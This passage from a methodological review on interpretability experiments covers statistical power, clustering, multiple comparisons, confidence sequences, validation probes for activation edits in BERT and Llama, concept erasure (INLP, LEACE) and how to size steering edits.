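Clustering can matter more than this in real data. Miller found that standard errors for a reading test with many questions about each passage tripled after allowing for the shared passages. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of AI code editing, ran each of 36 tasks 13 times and found design effects between 2.4 and 12.4. At the top of that range, 13 runs of a task gave barely more information than one. The study's original sample-size calculation had assumed that runs were independent.

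Researchers rarely know the correlation in advance, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that a small pilot can also underestimate the variance, so it is worth checking how wrong the guesses could be. In the invented example, a correlation of 0.5 would raise the minimum detectable effect to 0.39, and the plan would only just be adequate. The simplest safe analysis averages the changes within each template and treats the 40 averages as the data. This works when the templates are the same size, and it needs no estimate of the correlation.

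### Seeds and sites

A random seed fixes the random choices in a computation. If the outcome is a logit difference and the edit involves no randomness, running the same edit on the same prompt with a new seed gives the same result, so running 400 prompts with three seeds each still gives only 400 observations.

Seeds matter where something is random, such as sampled text or a randomly drawn direction used for comparison. In Eftekharizadeh's experiment, they affected only the comparison edits. Eftekharizadeh fixed three seeds beforehand and reported the results for each, which prevented anyone from picking the most favourable. For sampled text, repeated runs reduce only the noise that comes from sampling. In one of Miller's invented examples, which has 198 questions, taking ten answers per question instead of one reduces the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. More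 answers would help little, because most of the remaining variation is between questions.

Researchers often test many layers and positions. If they test twelve sites at the 5 percent level and none matters, they still have a good chance of finding at least one apparent effect. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 percent by the number of tests. This makes each test stricter and so raises the minimum detectable effect, from 0.28 to 0.37 logits if twelve layers are tested in the invented example.

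Correcting for many comparisons can make effects much harder to detect. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), which examined language models as substitutes for survey respondents, compared 37 models in 666 pairs. With 100 observations per comparison, correcting for all those pairs raised the minimum detectable effect from 0.28 to 0.48 standard deviations. Such corrections protect against false discoveries but make every null result less informative, so researchers who expect nulls have good reason to test a few sites chosen in advance. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, automates corrections of this kind, clustered standard errors and power calculations.

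### A study whose controls were too small

Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Outcome Monitors*, ran into these limits in experiments on AI agents that use software tools. When a tool returned a suspicious result, their system attached a warning and a list of alternative tools, which substantially raised the share of tasks that agents completed. To find out which part of the message was responsible, they then ran controls using 114 pairs of runs (57 tasks on each of two models).

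In a control experiment by Panthi and Abdelfattah, agents completed 40 of 114 tasks with a warning that described the specific problem and 43 with a generic one. They calculated by simulation that their controls with 114 pairs could reliably detect only effects of 17 to 19 percentage points or more. The whole system had improved completion by about 17 points in the main experiment, so a control could have missed an effect as large as the one they were trying to explain. They state that these null results do not show that the conditions are equivalent.

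Their confidence intervals are somewhat more informative than those figures imply. The interval for specific versus generic warnings ran from −11.4 to +6.1 points. By the 2.8 rule, an interval that wide gives a minimum detectable effect of about 12.5 points, so the simulated data may have been noisier. The interval is still compatible with a specific warning helping by 6 points or doing harm by 11.

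### Looking at the data more than once

These calculations assume that the researchers choose the number of prompts in advance, run them all and analyse the results once. In practice, researchers often check the results after, say, 100 prompts and then decide whether to continue. An ordinary 95 percent confidence interval is not valid in that case, because each check is another chance for the interval to miss the true value. Stopping when the result looks right also makes a misleading result more likely. For example, a researcher hoping for a null result could stop as soon as the average drifted close to zero.

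Asiaee adapts a statistical method for this situation to interpretability and calls it Certified Interventional Fidelity. Instead of a single interval, it uses a *confidence sequence*, which adds a new interval after each observation. There is a 95 percent probability that all of the intervals contain the true value. Researchers can therefore look at the results whenever they like and stop for any reason.

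The simplest confidence sequence divides the permitted 5 percent chance of error among all possible looks at the data. The look after n observations gets a share proportional to 1/n², and these shares add up to 5 percent even if the experiment never ends. The resulting intervals are wider than those for a single look. For a score between 0 and 1, the confidence sequence at 400 observations extends 0.142 on either side of the average, while a comparable interval for a single look extends 0.068.

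Both of those intervals allow for the noisiest data possible, so Asiaee also uses one based on betting. For each candidate value of the true average, an imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets that the observations will differ from it. If the candidate is correct, the game is fair, and the gambler has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20 units. The method therefore rules out any candidate against which the gambler has reached 20. When the data vary little, the gambler can profit from small discrepancies, so the method rules out wrong candidates quickly.

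Asiaee tested both versions on 13 attention heads in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model. Together, these heads help the model work out who receives an object in a sentence. The simple version needed 1,875 runs to establish that restoring the heads recovered at least 90 percent of the behaviour, while the betting version needed 102. Asiaee also simulated a researcher who checked after every ten observations and stopped as soon as the interval excluded a chosen value. The 95 percent betting intervals still contained the true value in 96.6 percent of 500 experiments.

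The choice of confidence interval can produce a null result. In a comparison of two simplified networks, Asiaee estimated a difference of −0.033. The simple interval (±0.067) included zero, but the betting interval (±0.016) did not.

The method needs a score with fixed limits, and the logit difference in the invented example has none. Asiaee suggests clipping extreme values, and for patching uses a score that runs from 0, no recovery, to 1, full recovery. A 0-to-1 score would be a poor choice when the true effect may be zero, because clipping would turn every negative change into a zero and push the average upwards. A range symmetric around zero avoids this. But if the researchers clipped changes at plus and minus 8.0 logits, the simple sequence would extend 2.3 logits either way after 400 independent prompts, which is too wide for a threshold of 0.4. They would need the betting version,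 or one of the approximate methods that Asiaee mentions for scores without limits.

Confidence sequences also assume that inputs are drawn independently, but the prompts share templates. The researchers would have to use template averages, which leaves 40 observations instead of 400. On a small model, where 400 prompts take minutes, it is simpler to fix the number of prompts in advance and analyze the results once. Confidence sequences are more useful when each run needs so much computing that stopping early would save a lot.

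## Checking that the edit changed the representation

With 400 prompts, the invented experiment can detect an average drop of 0.28 logits, but this sensitivity doesn't help if the edit never changed the model's representation of the subject's number. Researchers usually check this with a *validation probe*, trained separately from any probe used to build the edit.

Canby and colleagues turned this idea into a full procedure in 2024. They tried it on BERT, but it works on any model whose activations researchers can read and edit.

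### Setting up the check

The first step is to split the data. Canby and colleagues used 40 percent of their sentences to train the probes that built the edits, another 40 percent to train the validation probes, and 20 percent to test the edits. If the same probe were used to build and check an edit, the edit might change only a quirk of that probe's training sentences and still appear to work. When prompts share templates, as in the invented example, researchers should keep each template in one part of the split, or the validation probe will have trained on near-copies of the test prompts.

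The validation data also need pruning. Canby and colleagues wanted to edit the number of a sentence's subject without changing the number of any distractor, but the two are correlated in natural text. Among their test sentences with a distractor, the distractor was singular for about 86 percent of singular subjects and about 71 percent of plural subjects. A probe for the subject's number can therefore rely partly on the distractor. To prevent this, they discarded validation sentences at random until the two numbers were independent. They left the correlation in the data used to build the edits, since most researchers' edits will have the same flaw.

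Next, researchers confirm that the validation probes can read unedited activations. At BERT's final layer, the probes identified the subject's number 99.4 percent of the time and the distractor's 88.4 percent. But 81.5 percent of the distractors were singular, so a probe that always answered "singular" would have scored nearly as well on them. Accuracy is therefore worth checking separately for each value of a property. If a probe is weak, its output may barely change when an edit damages the property, and researchers may miss the damage.

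Finally, researchers apply the edit to the model's activations on the test sentences, record the edited activations and run the validation probes on them. They record the activations at the site of the edit because probing a later layer would instead test whether the information has returned.

### Completeness, selectivity and reliability

A validation probe outputs a probability for each value of a property, such as 0.65 for singular and 0.35 for plural. Canby and colleagues measure how far this output is from what a perfect edit would produce, using *total variation distance* (TV), which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. TV ranges from 0, when the sets are identical, to 1, when they don't overlap.

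For an edit that switches a property to a new value, the ideal output puts all the probability on that value:

completeness = 1 − TV(output after the edit, all probability on the new value)

If the property has only two values, completeness is simply the probability that the probe gives to the new one. For an edit that removes a property with k values, the ideal output gives every value the same probability:

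completeness = 1 − (k / (k − 1)) × TV(output after the edit, equal probabilities)

With two values, an output of 50–50 therefore scores 1 and complete certainty scores 0.

Selectivity compares the probe's output for some other property before and after the edit:

selectivity = 1 − TV(output before, output after) / m

Here m is the largest possible shift from the starting point. If the probe gave "plural distractor" a probability of 0.9 before the edit and 0.7 after it, TV is 0.2, m is 0.9 and selectivity is 0.78. Researchers average both scores over the test sentences, and also average selectivity over all the other properties they measure.

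*Reliability* is the harmonic mean of the two:

reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, so it stays close to the lower of the two scores. An edit that does nothing has perfect selectivity but almost no completeness, so its reliability is close to zero, whereas an ordinary average would be about 0.5.

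For a null result, completeness matters more than the combined score. If behaviour didn't change, damage to other properties matters only if it offset the effect of the intended change. For example, in "The key to the cabinets", an edit that made the subject plural but also made the distractor singular could leave the verb unchanged in a model that relies on both.

In the invented example, the validation probe gives the switched number an average probability of 0.35 after the first edit and still gives the original number a higher one. The total variation distance from the ideal output is 0.65, so completeness is 0.35. The outcome barely changed, but the researchers can't yet count this null result as evidence that the model doesn't use the activation, because they mostly failed to change what the activation encodes.

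There is no reason to expect the outcome to change in proportion to the probe's probability. Swapping the noun in the text lowers the outcome by 8.0 logits, so a proportional effect would be 35 percent of that, or 2.8, but the edit lowered it by only 0.03. A later component might respond only when the activation crosses some threshold, and the edited activation hasn't even crossed the probe's threshold.

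The probe could average 0.35 by outputting 0.35 on every prompt, or by outputting nearly 1 on 140 prompts and nearly 0 on the other 260. The researchers should therefore look at the whole distribution, since knowing that an edit works on only some prompts can help them improve it.

### Six methods tested on BERT

Canby and colleagues scored six methods of editing a model's representation of the subject's grammatical number. They made each edit at the position of a masked verb. Two methods remove the number and four switch it.

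*Iterative nullspace projection* (INLP) removes the distinction between singular and plural from a model's activations. Researchers train a linear classifier to tell singular from plural, delete the direction it relies on from every activation, train a new classifier on what remains, and repeat. RLACE, another removal method, trains a linear classifier to predict the property while searching for a small set of directions whose deletion makes that prediction as inaccurate as possible. *AlterRep* uses the same classifiers as INLP, but instead of only deleting their directions, it pushes the activation to the singular or plural side of each classifier's boundary.

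The other three methods come from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel them. Researchers train a nonlinear probe, then calculate how to change the activation so that the probe classifies it as "plural". FGSM does this in one step, moving every number in the activation up or down by the same amount. PGD takes many small steps within a fixed limit on the total change, and AutoAttack combines several such attacks.

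These are the scores at BERT's final layer, with each method at the strength that gave it the highest reliability:

| Method | Effect on the property | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Switches it | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Switches it | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Switches it | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Switches it | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
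| INLP | Removes it | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Removes it | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

No method did well at every layer. The three adversarial methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12. The removal methods were the least reliable at almost every layer. Canby and colleagues suggest that BERT may encode number more linearly near the output.

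AlterRep's perfect score was also measured where one is easy to get. At the final layer, in the position of the missing verb, whether the subject is singular or plural is almost the same information as the verb form BERT is about to predict. A probe there may be measuring the outcome, but a manipulation check is supposed to be separate from the outcome. Researchers who edit a middle layer may not score as well.

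More complete edits generally changed BERT's behaviour more. BERT originally preferred the correct verb in 98.6 percent of the sentences, and AlterRep, which switches the grammatical number, brought this close to zero at most edit strengths. INLP and RLACE, which remove the number, had the least consistent effects. The two kinds of edit aren't quite comparable, since switching the number should make BERT choose the wrong verb, while removing it should only lower its accuracy to chance. Even so, someone who had tried only a removal method could have seen a small effect and underestimated how much BERT relies on number.

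### Why removal scored so low

INLP and AlterRep use the same classifiers, but INLP scored 0.33 for completeness and AlterRep 1.00. Canby and colleagues think the problem is removal itself. If researchers switch the grammatical number of "boy" in "The boy with the keys", the result should resemble the activation for "The boys with the keys". If they remove the number, the result has no corresponding sentence, because an English subject is either singular or plural. Researchers trained the validation probes only on activations from real sentences, so nobody knows what the probes should output for a "nullified" one.

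This explanation may mean that removal edits push the model into a state it never normally enters, which is a good reason to avoid them. It may also mean that the low scores partly reflect how the probes work, and that the edits removed more than those scores suggest. Words such as "sheep" could help settle this. "The sheep" can take a singular or plural verb, so researchers could see what a probe outputs when the number really is ambiguous.

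The completeness formula may also be too strict. Canby and colleagues require the probe to give singular and plural equal probabilities after a removal. But about 70 percent of their subjects were singular, so a probe might well output 70–30 when the representation contains no information about number. That output has a completeness of only 0.60, even if the edit removed everything.

Some of the information about number probably did survive, in a form that linear methods can't remove. The main results come from nonlinear validation probes, which were more accurate than linear ones at every layer. When Canby and colleagues used linear validation probes instead, the removal methods scored higher on completeness, but their ranking stayed the same.

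Researchers who remove a property can run two checks. They can apply the original validation probe, which was trained on normal activations, to see whether it still detects the property. They can also train a new probe on the edited activations to see whether the information is still there in a form the original probe misses. The model's later layers are more like the original probe, since they don't retrain after an edit. But if the new probe finds nothing either, the researchers can rule out that the original probe failed only because the edited activations differed from its training data.

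### The same check on a larger model

*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026) applied the same measures to newer models, including Llama-3-8B-Instruct. On sentences from the same Wikipedia collection, AlterRep again changed the number almost completely (completeness 0.95), but its selectivity was 0.65. FGSM (completeness 0.58, selectivity 0.33) and PGD (completeness 0.54, selectivity 0.41) did much worse than they had on BERT. An edit that works on one model can therefore fail on another, so researchers can't rely on a score from an earlier paper instead of running their own check.

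The quality of an edit also depended on the probe used to build it. On some tasks with Pythia-70m, the probe's accuracy fell to around 70 percent, and the edits became unstable until Khorasani and colleagues trained the probe on more data.

Their method, HDMI, doesn't use such a probe. It calculates which change to the activation would raise the logit of one verb and lower the logit of the other, then makes that change in small steps. On Llama, it reached a completeness of 0.94 and a selectivity of 0.81. This gave it a reliability of 0.87, compared with 0.77 for AlterRep. Raising the new verb's logit without lowering the old verb's reduced completeness to 0.74.

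However, HDMI is a poor way to find out whether a model uses a property. At the final layer, it subtracts the vector that scores "is" from the vector that scores "are" and adds a multiple of the result to the activation. This raises the score of "are" relative to "is" even if the model never represented the subject's number. The verb changes by construction, so the experiment couldn't have given a null result. Khorasani and colleagues avoided this circularity by judging their edits only with validation probes, not by the model's output, but their test doesn't show whether the model uses the property.

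Selectivity also depends on which other property researchers choose to measure. Khorasani and colleagues tested several sets of constructed sentences in which the other property was the type of preposition near the verb. In the set about gender, with prompts like "John walked because", all four methods had a selectivity of 1.0000 on both models, probably because those prompts contain no prepositions, so the property never varied and the edit had nothing to disturb.

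### What erasure can guarantee

A manipulation check is still necessary when a removal method comes with a mathematical proof, because these proofs cover less than researchers usually need.

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) popularized removal as a way to test what a model uses. The paper used INLP to delete a grammatical property from BERT's activations, repeating the procedure until new linear classifiers could predict the property no better than by guessing its most common value. It then measured how well BERT could still predict words. Deleting the broad part of speech (noun, verb and so on) from the final layer cut accuracy from 94.1 to 61.9 percent.

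Elazar and colleagues also found a null result. A linear probe could tell whether a word began a phrase 85 percent of the time, against 59 percent for guessing, but deleting this information changed BERT's accuracy at predicting words only from 94.0 to 94.2 percent. They concluded that BERT does not use the information for prediction at that point in the network, and suggested that an earlier layer might already have used it. The conclusion is fairly strong because only the matrix that scores words used the edited activation, and that matrix is linear, so a linear check suited it well. When they instead hid each word from BERT, as in its training, the same deletion lowered accuracy from 57.7 to 56.9 percent, slightly more than deleting random directions did.

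*LEACE* (2023), which introduced the eraser of that name, reports that after 20 rounds of INLP had deleted 360 dimensions of BERT's activations, part of speech could still be predicted better than chance. LEACE deleted only 17 dimensions, after which no linear classifier could predict part of speech better than chance.

LEACE relies on the fact that a linear classifier can't do better than guessing, under any of the usual loss functions, exactly when the average activation is the same for every value of the property. To see why equal averages are enough, take a classifier that scores an activation h as w·h + b. Its average score on singular subjects is w·(average singular activation) + b, so if the plural average activation is the same, the average scores are the same for every choice of w. The usual loss functions are convex, so varying the score around its average can't reduce the expected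 loss, and the classifier does at least as well by giving every activation the same score.

The eraser therefore has to make the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible. For a property with two values, let d be the difference between the two average activations, μ the overall average and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how the activations vary. LEACE then reduces to

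h′ = h − d × [dᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [dᵀΣ⁻¹d]

This resembles the ordinary formula for ablating a direction, except that Σ⁻¹ accounts for how the dimensions vary together, which lets LEACE disturb the rest of the activation less.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated some of the BERT experiments in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. Deleting detailed part-of-speech information with INLP lowered accuracy from 94.1 to 14.6 percent, but deleting the same number of random directions lowered it to 4.9 percent. The INLP drop therefore can't be attributed to the loss of part-of-speech information. With LEACE, accuracy fell to 71.0 percent, but a matching random deletion left it at 94.0 percent.

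The guarantee has three gaps that matter for null results. The first is that it covers only linear readers, and most of a language model isn't linear. Suppose every singular subject has the value 0 along some direction, while half the plural subjects have +1 and half have −1. The averages are equal, so LEACE has nothing to remove, but a component that responds to the size of the value can still separate singular from plural perfectly. *LEACE* conjectures that no practical method can block every nonlinear reader without damaging the activation, unless researchers know in detail how the data arose.

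The guarantee also holds only on the data used to fit the eraser. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, point out that a fully trained linear probe will always perform at chance on those data, so this result is not evidence that the edit worked. On new sentences, small errors in the estimated averages can leave the property readable. Researchers need to train and test the probe on sentences that were not used to fit the eraser.

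Information can also remain within subgroups, which is harder to spot. In a study of chest X-rays, He and colleagues erased the information about whether a patient had a chest tube, a common treatment for a collapsed lung. The information seemed to be gone across all the patients, but a classifier could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. They proved that when two properties are correlated, a linear eraser can't remove one both overall and within each group defined by the other without also destroying the linear information about the other.

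The same thing could happen with grammatical number. An activation might store only whether the subject and the distractor match in number. If the two numbers are independent in the text, and half of singular subjects and half of plural subjects match their distractors, no probe could read the subject's number from this activation alone. But a later component could work it out by combining the match information with the distractor's number, taken from another position. An edit that left the match information intact would therefore pass the usual check without removing what the model uses. Researchers can look for this by testing the probe separately on sentences with singular and plural distractors.

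### Probes that read a correlated property

Every method in this section that uses a probe depends on what the probe learned. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe may rely partly on a correlated property even when the target property alone would give it perfect accuracy.

A probe trained to read one property can also pick up another, because training rewards a wide gap between the classes as well as correct answers. In a made-up example, an activation has two coordinates, the first for the subject's number and the second for the distractor's. Sentences with singular subjects sit at (1, 1) and (3, −1), and those with plural subjects sit at (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). A probe that uses only the first coordinate classifies every sentence correctly, and its nearest examples are 1 unit from the boundary. A probe that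 adds the two coordinates is also always correct, but its nearest examples are (1 + 1)/√2 = 1.41 units away. Standard training therefore learns the second probe, which mixes the two properties.

If researchers delete that probe's direction, as INLP does in its first round, the singular sentences at (1, 1) move to (0, 0) and lose both properties. Those at (3, −1) move to (2, −2), so their subject's number is still easy to read and their distractor coordinate has doubled in size. The edit is both incomplete and unselective. Further rounds remove more of the subject's number, but also more of everything else. In experiments on four datasets, Kumar and colleagues found that INLP damaged other information more as the correlation grew, until the model's accuracy on its main task fell to chance.

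Critics of amnesic probing conclude that it is flawed because it needs a good probe to begin with. Canby and colleagues reply that the earlier evidence concerned only linear removal, and usually models that researchers retrained after the edit. In their own tests, AlterRep, which switches a property's value, did far better than INLP, which removes the property, even though both used the same imperfect classifiers. This supports switching edits, at least near BERT's output, but the probes used to validate an edit can also mix properties. Barez and colleagues give the example of a probe for part of speech that really detects how common a word is. Pruning such correlations from the validation data is therefore important, but it only deals with the ones researchers know about.

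### What a passed check leaves open

Suppose the researchers in the invented example improve their edit until completeness reaches 1.00. This would show that the edit changed the subject's number as measured by the validation probe, but the model may extract number from its activations differently than the probe does.

Training the validation probe on separate data only partly addresses this problem. Two probes of the same type, trained on activations from the same layer for similar sentences, will tend to learn nearly the same direction, and the model may not use that direction. Khorasani and colleagues give this risk as a reason for building edits without probes.

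*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) describes what may be a case of this. In one part of the multimodal model BAGEL, a probe that used the whole activation was at least 99.9 percent accurate, but edits there along one or several directions did not produce the spatially selective effect the study was looking for. A probe limited to a single direction was only 72.9 percent accurate, so much of the information the full probe used lay outside that direction. In Chameleon-7B, a single-direction probe was perfectly accurate at the layer the study edited, and editing one direction worked.

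Validation probes are more useful when they could disagree with one another. Researchers can train a linear probe and a nonlinear one, or train a probe on one kind of sentence and test it on another. In the invented example, they could train it on "The key to the cabinets" and test it on "The key that opens the cabinets". If the edit changes one probe's output but not the other's, the researchers have probably changed only part of the representation, or something correlated with it. If all the probes agree, they are less likely to be mismatched with the model, though they could still all miss the same thing.

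## Choosing how large the edit should be

In the invented example, the first edit reached a completeness of only 0.35, perhaps because it was too small. To check, the researchers need to know how far the activation moves when the subject's number changes in the text itself. This distance is the *natural scale* of the edit.

### Measuring the natural scale

The researchers run pairs of prompts that differ only in the subject's number, such as "The key to the cabinets" and "The keys to the cabinets", and record the activation at the site of the edit. If v is the direction they plan to edit, each pair gives two measurements:

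gap along the direction = (h_plural − h_singular)·v / ‖v‖

total gap = ‖h_plural − h_singular‖

In the example, the average gap along v is 6 units. The first edit moved the activation by 2 units, a third of the natural scale. That left it short of the midpoint between the typical singular and plural activations, so the validation probe predictably still classified it as "singular".

The total gap shows how much of the natural change an edit along v leaves out. If the total gap were 10 units, a 6-unit edit would miss a difference of 8 units in other directions, because 6² + 8² = 10². Some of that difference might reflect the spelling of "keys", but some might be part of how the model stores grammatical number.

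Averaging can make the natural scale look too small. For example, two differences that are each 10 units long and at right angles have an average 7.1 units long. An edit that adds the average difference may therefore be smaller than the difference in any real pair of sentences, so it helps to report the typical size of the individual differences as well.

Researchers often report only the coefficient that multiplies their edit vector, which is a poor measure of the edit's size. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) notes that one fixed strength can be negligible at one site and overwhelming at another, because activations differ in size between layers and models. It therefore expresses strength as a fraction of the activation's own norm, while *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) divides by the typical norm at the layer. Both methods make edits comparable across layers,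 but neither shows whether an edit is natural in size. If activations in the example had a norm of 100, an edit of 20 percent would be more than three times the natural gap.

An activation's norm can reveal a very large edit. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) found that in each layer of Llama-3.1-8B from the fourth onwards, the standard deviation of activation norms was only 1.7 to 8.0 percent of their mean. An edit that raises the norm by half therefore takes it far outside the usual range. But adding 6 units at right angles to an activation of norm 100 raises its norm only to 100.2, so a typical norm doesn't show that the activation is otherwise typical.

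### Increasing the dose

The natural scale is a unit of measurement, and it doesn't predict how well an edit will work. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no meaningful relationship, across 50 behaviours, between how far apart the positive and negative examples were and how well the edits worked. Researchers therefore try several sizes and plot the outcome against size, which gives a *dose-response curve*. They should also run the manipulation check at every size.

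When the researchers in the example increase the edit to 6 units, completeness rises from 0.35 to 0.95, but the outcome changes by only −0.05 logits. The edit's small size is now a much weaker explanation for the first null result, because the activation has moved as far along v as it does when the noun changes, and the validation probe outputs "plural".

Small edits can have almost no effect even at a site the model depends on. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) gradually moved the activations just after the first layer from those of one prompt to those of another. The output barely changed until the activations crossed a boundary, then changed sharply. There was usually only one boundary between two prompts. An edit that goes a third of the way could therefore do nothing even if the full change would reverse the output.

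Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, measured where such plateaus end. They rotated an early activation towards a chosen direction, keeping its norm constant, and recorded how far the activation near the end of the model moved. On one measure of the response, the most sensitive directions were about 70 times as responsive as the least sensitive. The plateaus may exist because the model corrects small errors, but Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim say they could also reflect a more general robustness. Either way, a null result from a small edit doesn't show that a larger edit would also have no effect.

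Curves of effect against edit strength can take other shapes. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) found nearly straight curves in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and summarized each by its slope. A single slope would poorly describe the curves in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026), where some effects grew until the output collapsed, and another edit worsened performance at medium strengths before producing a new, stable behaviour at high strengths. An average can also hide opposite effects on different prompts, so *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports the share of prompts on which the edit moved the outcome in the wrong direction.

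### A flat curve with a manipulation check

*Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?* (Fan, 2026) combined a dose-response curve with a manipulation check. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered questionnaires in the role of 100 different people. In one condition, it first wrote about an event the person had no control over. In others, Fan instead steered the model with a direction derived from real people's writing about such events. For the check, the model rated how much control the person felt. One of the outcomes was the person's desire for predictability. Both were measured on seven-point scales.

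| Strength of the edit | Sense of control | Desire for predictability | Usable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 5.29 | 97% |
| 1.8 | 3.14 | 5.28 | 97% |
| 2.5 | 2.92 | 5.22 | 93% |
| 3.2 | 2.86 | 5.20 | 91% |
| 3.9 | 2.39 | 4.75 | 77% |

The writing task lowered the sense of control (the manipulation check) by 0.63 points, compared with writing about an event the person did control. At a strength of 3.2, the edit lowered it by 1.39 points, more than twice as much, while the desire for predictability (the outcome) fell by only 0.09. Up to that strength, the edit changed the check but barely changed the outcome, as expected if the outcome doesn't depend on the state being edited.

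The drop at 3.9 is hard to interpret. Nearly a quarter of the answers were unusable, and the rest may not be representative. Fan also applied the reverse edit, which raised the sense of control but lowered the desire for predictability to 4.73. If a weaker sense of control had caused the drop, the reverse edit should have raised the desire for predictability. Something else in the direction may have caused the drop, since Fan notes that the direction mixes emotion with the topic and wording of the writing task.

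When researchers have no natural activation gap to measure, they can use the check to calibrate the edit. In a similar experiment on gratitude, Fan found that a strength of about 2.7 matched the writing task's effect on the check. Fan applied each edit at three successive layers, so the total shift was up to three times the stated strength.

### When the direction is wrong

A flat curve can't show that the model doesn't use a property if the edit points in the wrong direction. If a later component reads the activation along a direction u that is orthogonal to the edit direction v, increasing the dose doesn't change what the component reads, even when completeness is high.

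If the directions overlap even slightly, a large enough edit will work. If both vectors have length 1 and u·v = 0.05, a 6-unit edit changes the component's input by only 0.3 units. Changing it by 6 would take an edit of 120 units, 20 times the natural scale. A researcher who kept enlarging the edit until the verb changed might conclude that v was the model's number direction, when it was nearly orthogonal to u, the direction the model reads.

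### An edit that worked at natural size

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, tested edits in a task where they knew exactly what should happen next. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. Part of the state was a bit, 0 or 1, that depended on the order of the moves. They used two sets of rules for updating the bit, based on the mathematical groups Q8 and D8.

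At the token where the model had written the bit, they edited the activation to represent the opposite value and left the written text unchanged. They calculated the difference between the average activations for the two states, kept the part in a 16-dimensional subspace (a *rank-16* edit), and added it once. The edit was therefore about as large as the natural difference within that subspace.

A model that uses the edited bit should apply the next move to the new state. The model did so on 80 percent of items in Q8 and 91 percent in D8, compared with about 2 percent for random edits of the same rank. Replacing the whole activation worked no better. In a second model, Mistral-7B, the figures were 93 and 94 percent.

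Shih and colleagues also checked that the edit wasn't just pushing the model towards a particular answer. When they changed the next move, the model's answer changed accordingly. They then patched in an activation from a real run in which the same state had led to a different next bit. In Q8, the model followed the current move on 80 percent of items and the other run's continuation on 20 percent.

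An edit in D8 shows how a wrong direction can produce a false null. Reducing the edit to the single direction that accounted for most of the difference between the states made it fail, and adding a second direction restored the effect. The model was using the bit, but mostly not along the first direction.

### Steering vectors far above natural size

Shih and colleagues then studied *function vectors*, a popular kind of edit meant to make a model perform a task. They gave the model ten worked examples, such as English words with Spanish translations, followed by a new word. They then shuffled the translations so the examples no longer demonstrated the task, and added the function vector at the last token to try to restore the model's performance on it. They built the vector from the average outputs of selected attention heads on correctly matched examples.

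The experiments tested Qwen2.5-7B on putting verbs into the past tense and Llama-3.1-8B on translation, measuring how strongly the model preferred the right answer to an alternative. The comparison intervention replaced the last token's activation with the one from a correctly matched prompt, at the chosen layer and every later one. This made the model choose the right answer on all 64 prompts, and the other effects were expressed as fractions of its effect.

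| Edit at the last token | Qwen, past tense | Llama, translation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct activations at this and every later layer | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Function vector at full size | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Function vector at natural size | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Correct activation at this layer only | 0.014 | −0.015 |

The effective vectors were 77 times as large as the median natural change in Qwen (210.80 against 2.74) and 26 times as large in Llama (20.22 against 0.78). When scaled down to natural size, they had almost no effect. In Qwen, the effect shrank roughly in proportion to the vector's size (0.54 divided by 77 is 0.007), so we don't need a threshold to explain the drop.

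The last row of the table suggests that the natural-size null came from the choice of site rather than the small dose. Even the activation that the model produces on a correct prompt had almost no effect when Shih and colleagues inserted it at that layer alone, and the later layers could still read the shuffled examples at earlier tokens. The null is therefore good evidence that this one activation isn't enough to restore the task. It would be a false null if taken to mean that the model doesn't represent the task anywhere.

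The full-size vectors changed behaviour, but this doesn't show that the model normally uses such a vector. In Qwen, a function vector for a different task worked at least as well at the same size. Shih and colleagues also assigned the answers to arbitrary labels and then swapped the labels. The unedited models usually followed the new assignment, but the vector's effect did not reverse. They chose tasks and layers where steering worked well, so their results don't show how often effective vectors are this large.

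In the state-tracking task, a function vector produced the intended next state on 64 percent of Q8 items, compared with 80 percent for the rank-16 edit. But the function vector was 2.2 times as large as the rank-16 edit and lay mostly outside the subspace that edit used. Two edits can therefore have similar effects on behaviour while changing quite different things inside the model.

### Activations that no input produces

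Even an edit of natural size can put the model in an unnatural state. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that three common kinds of edit shifted activations away from their natural distribution. They also built a small network to show why this matters.

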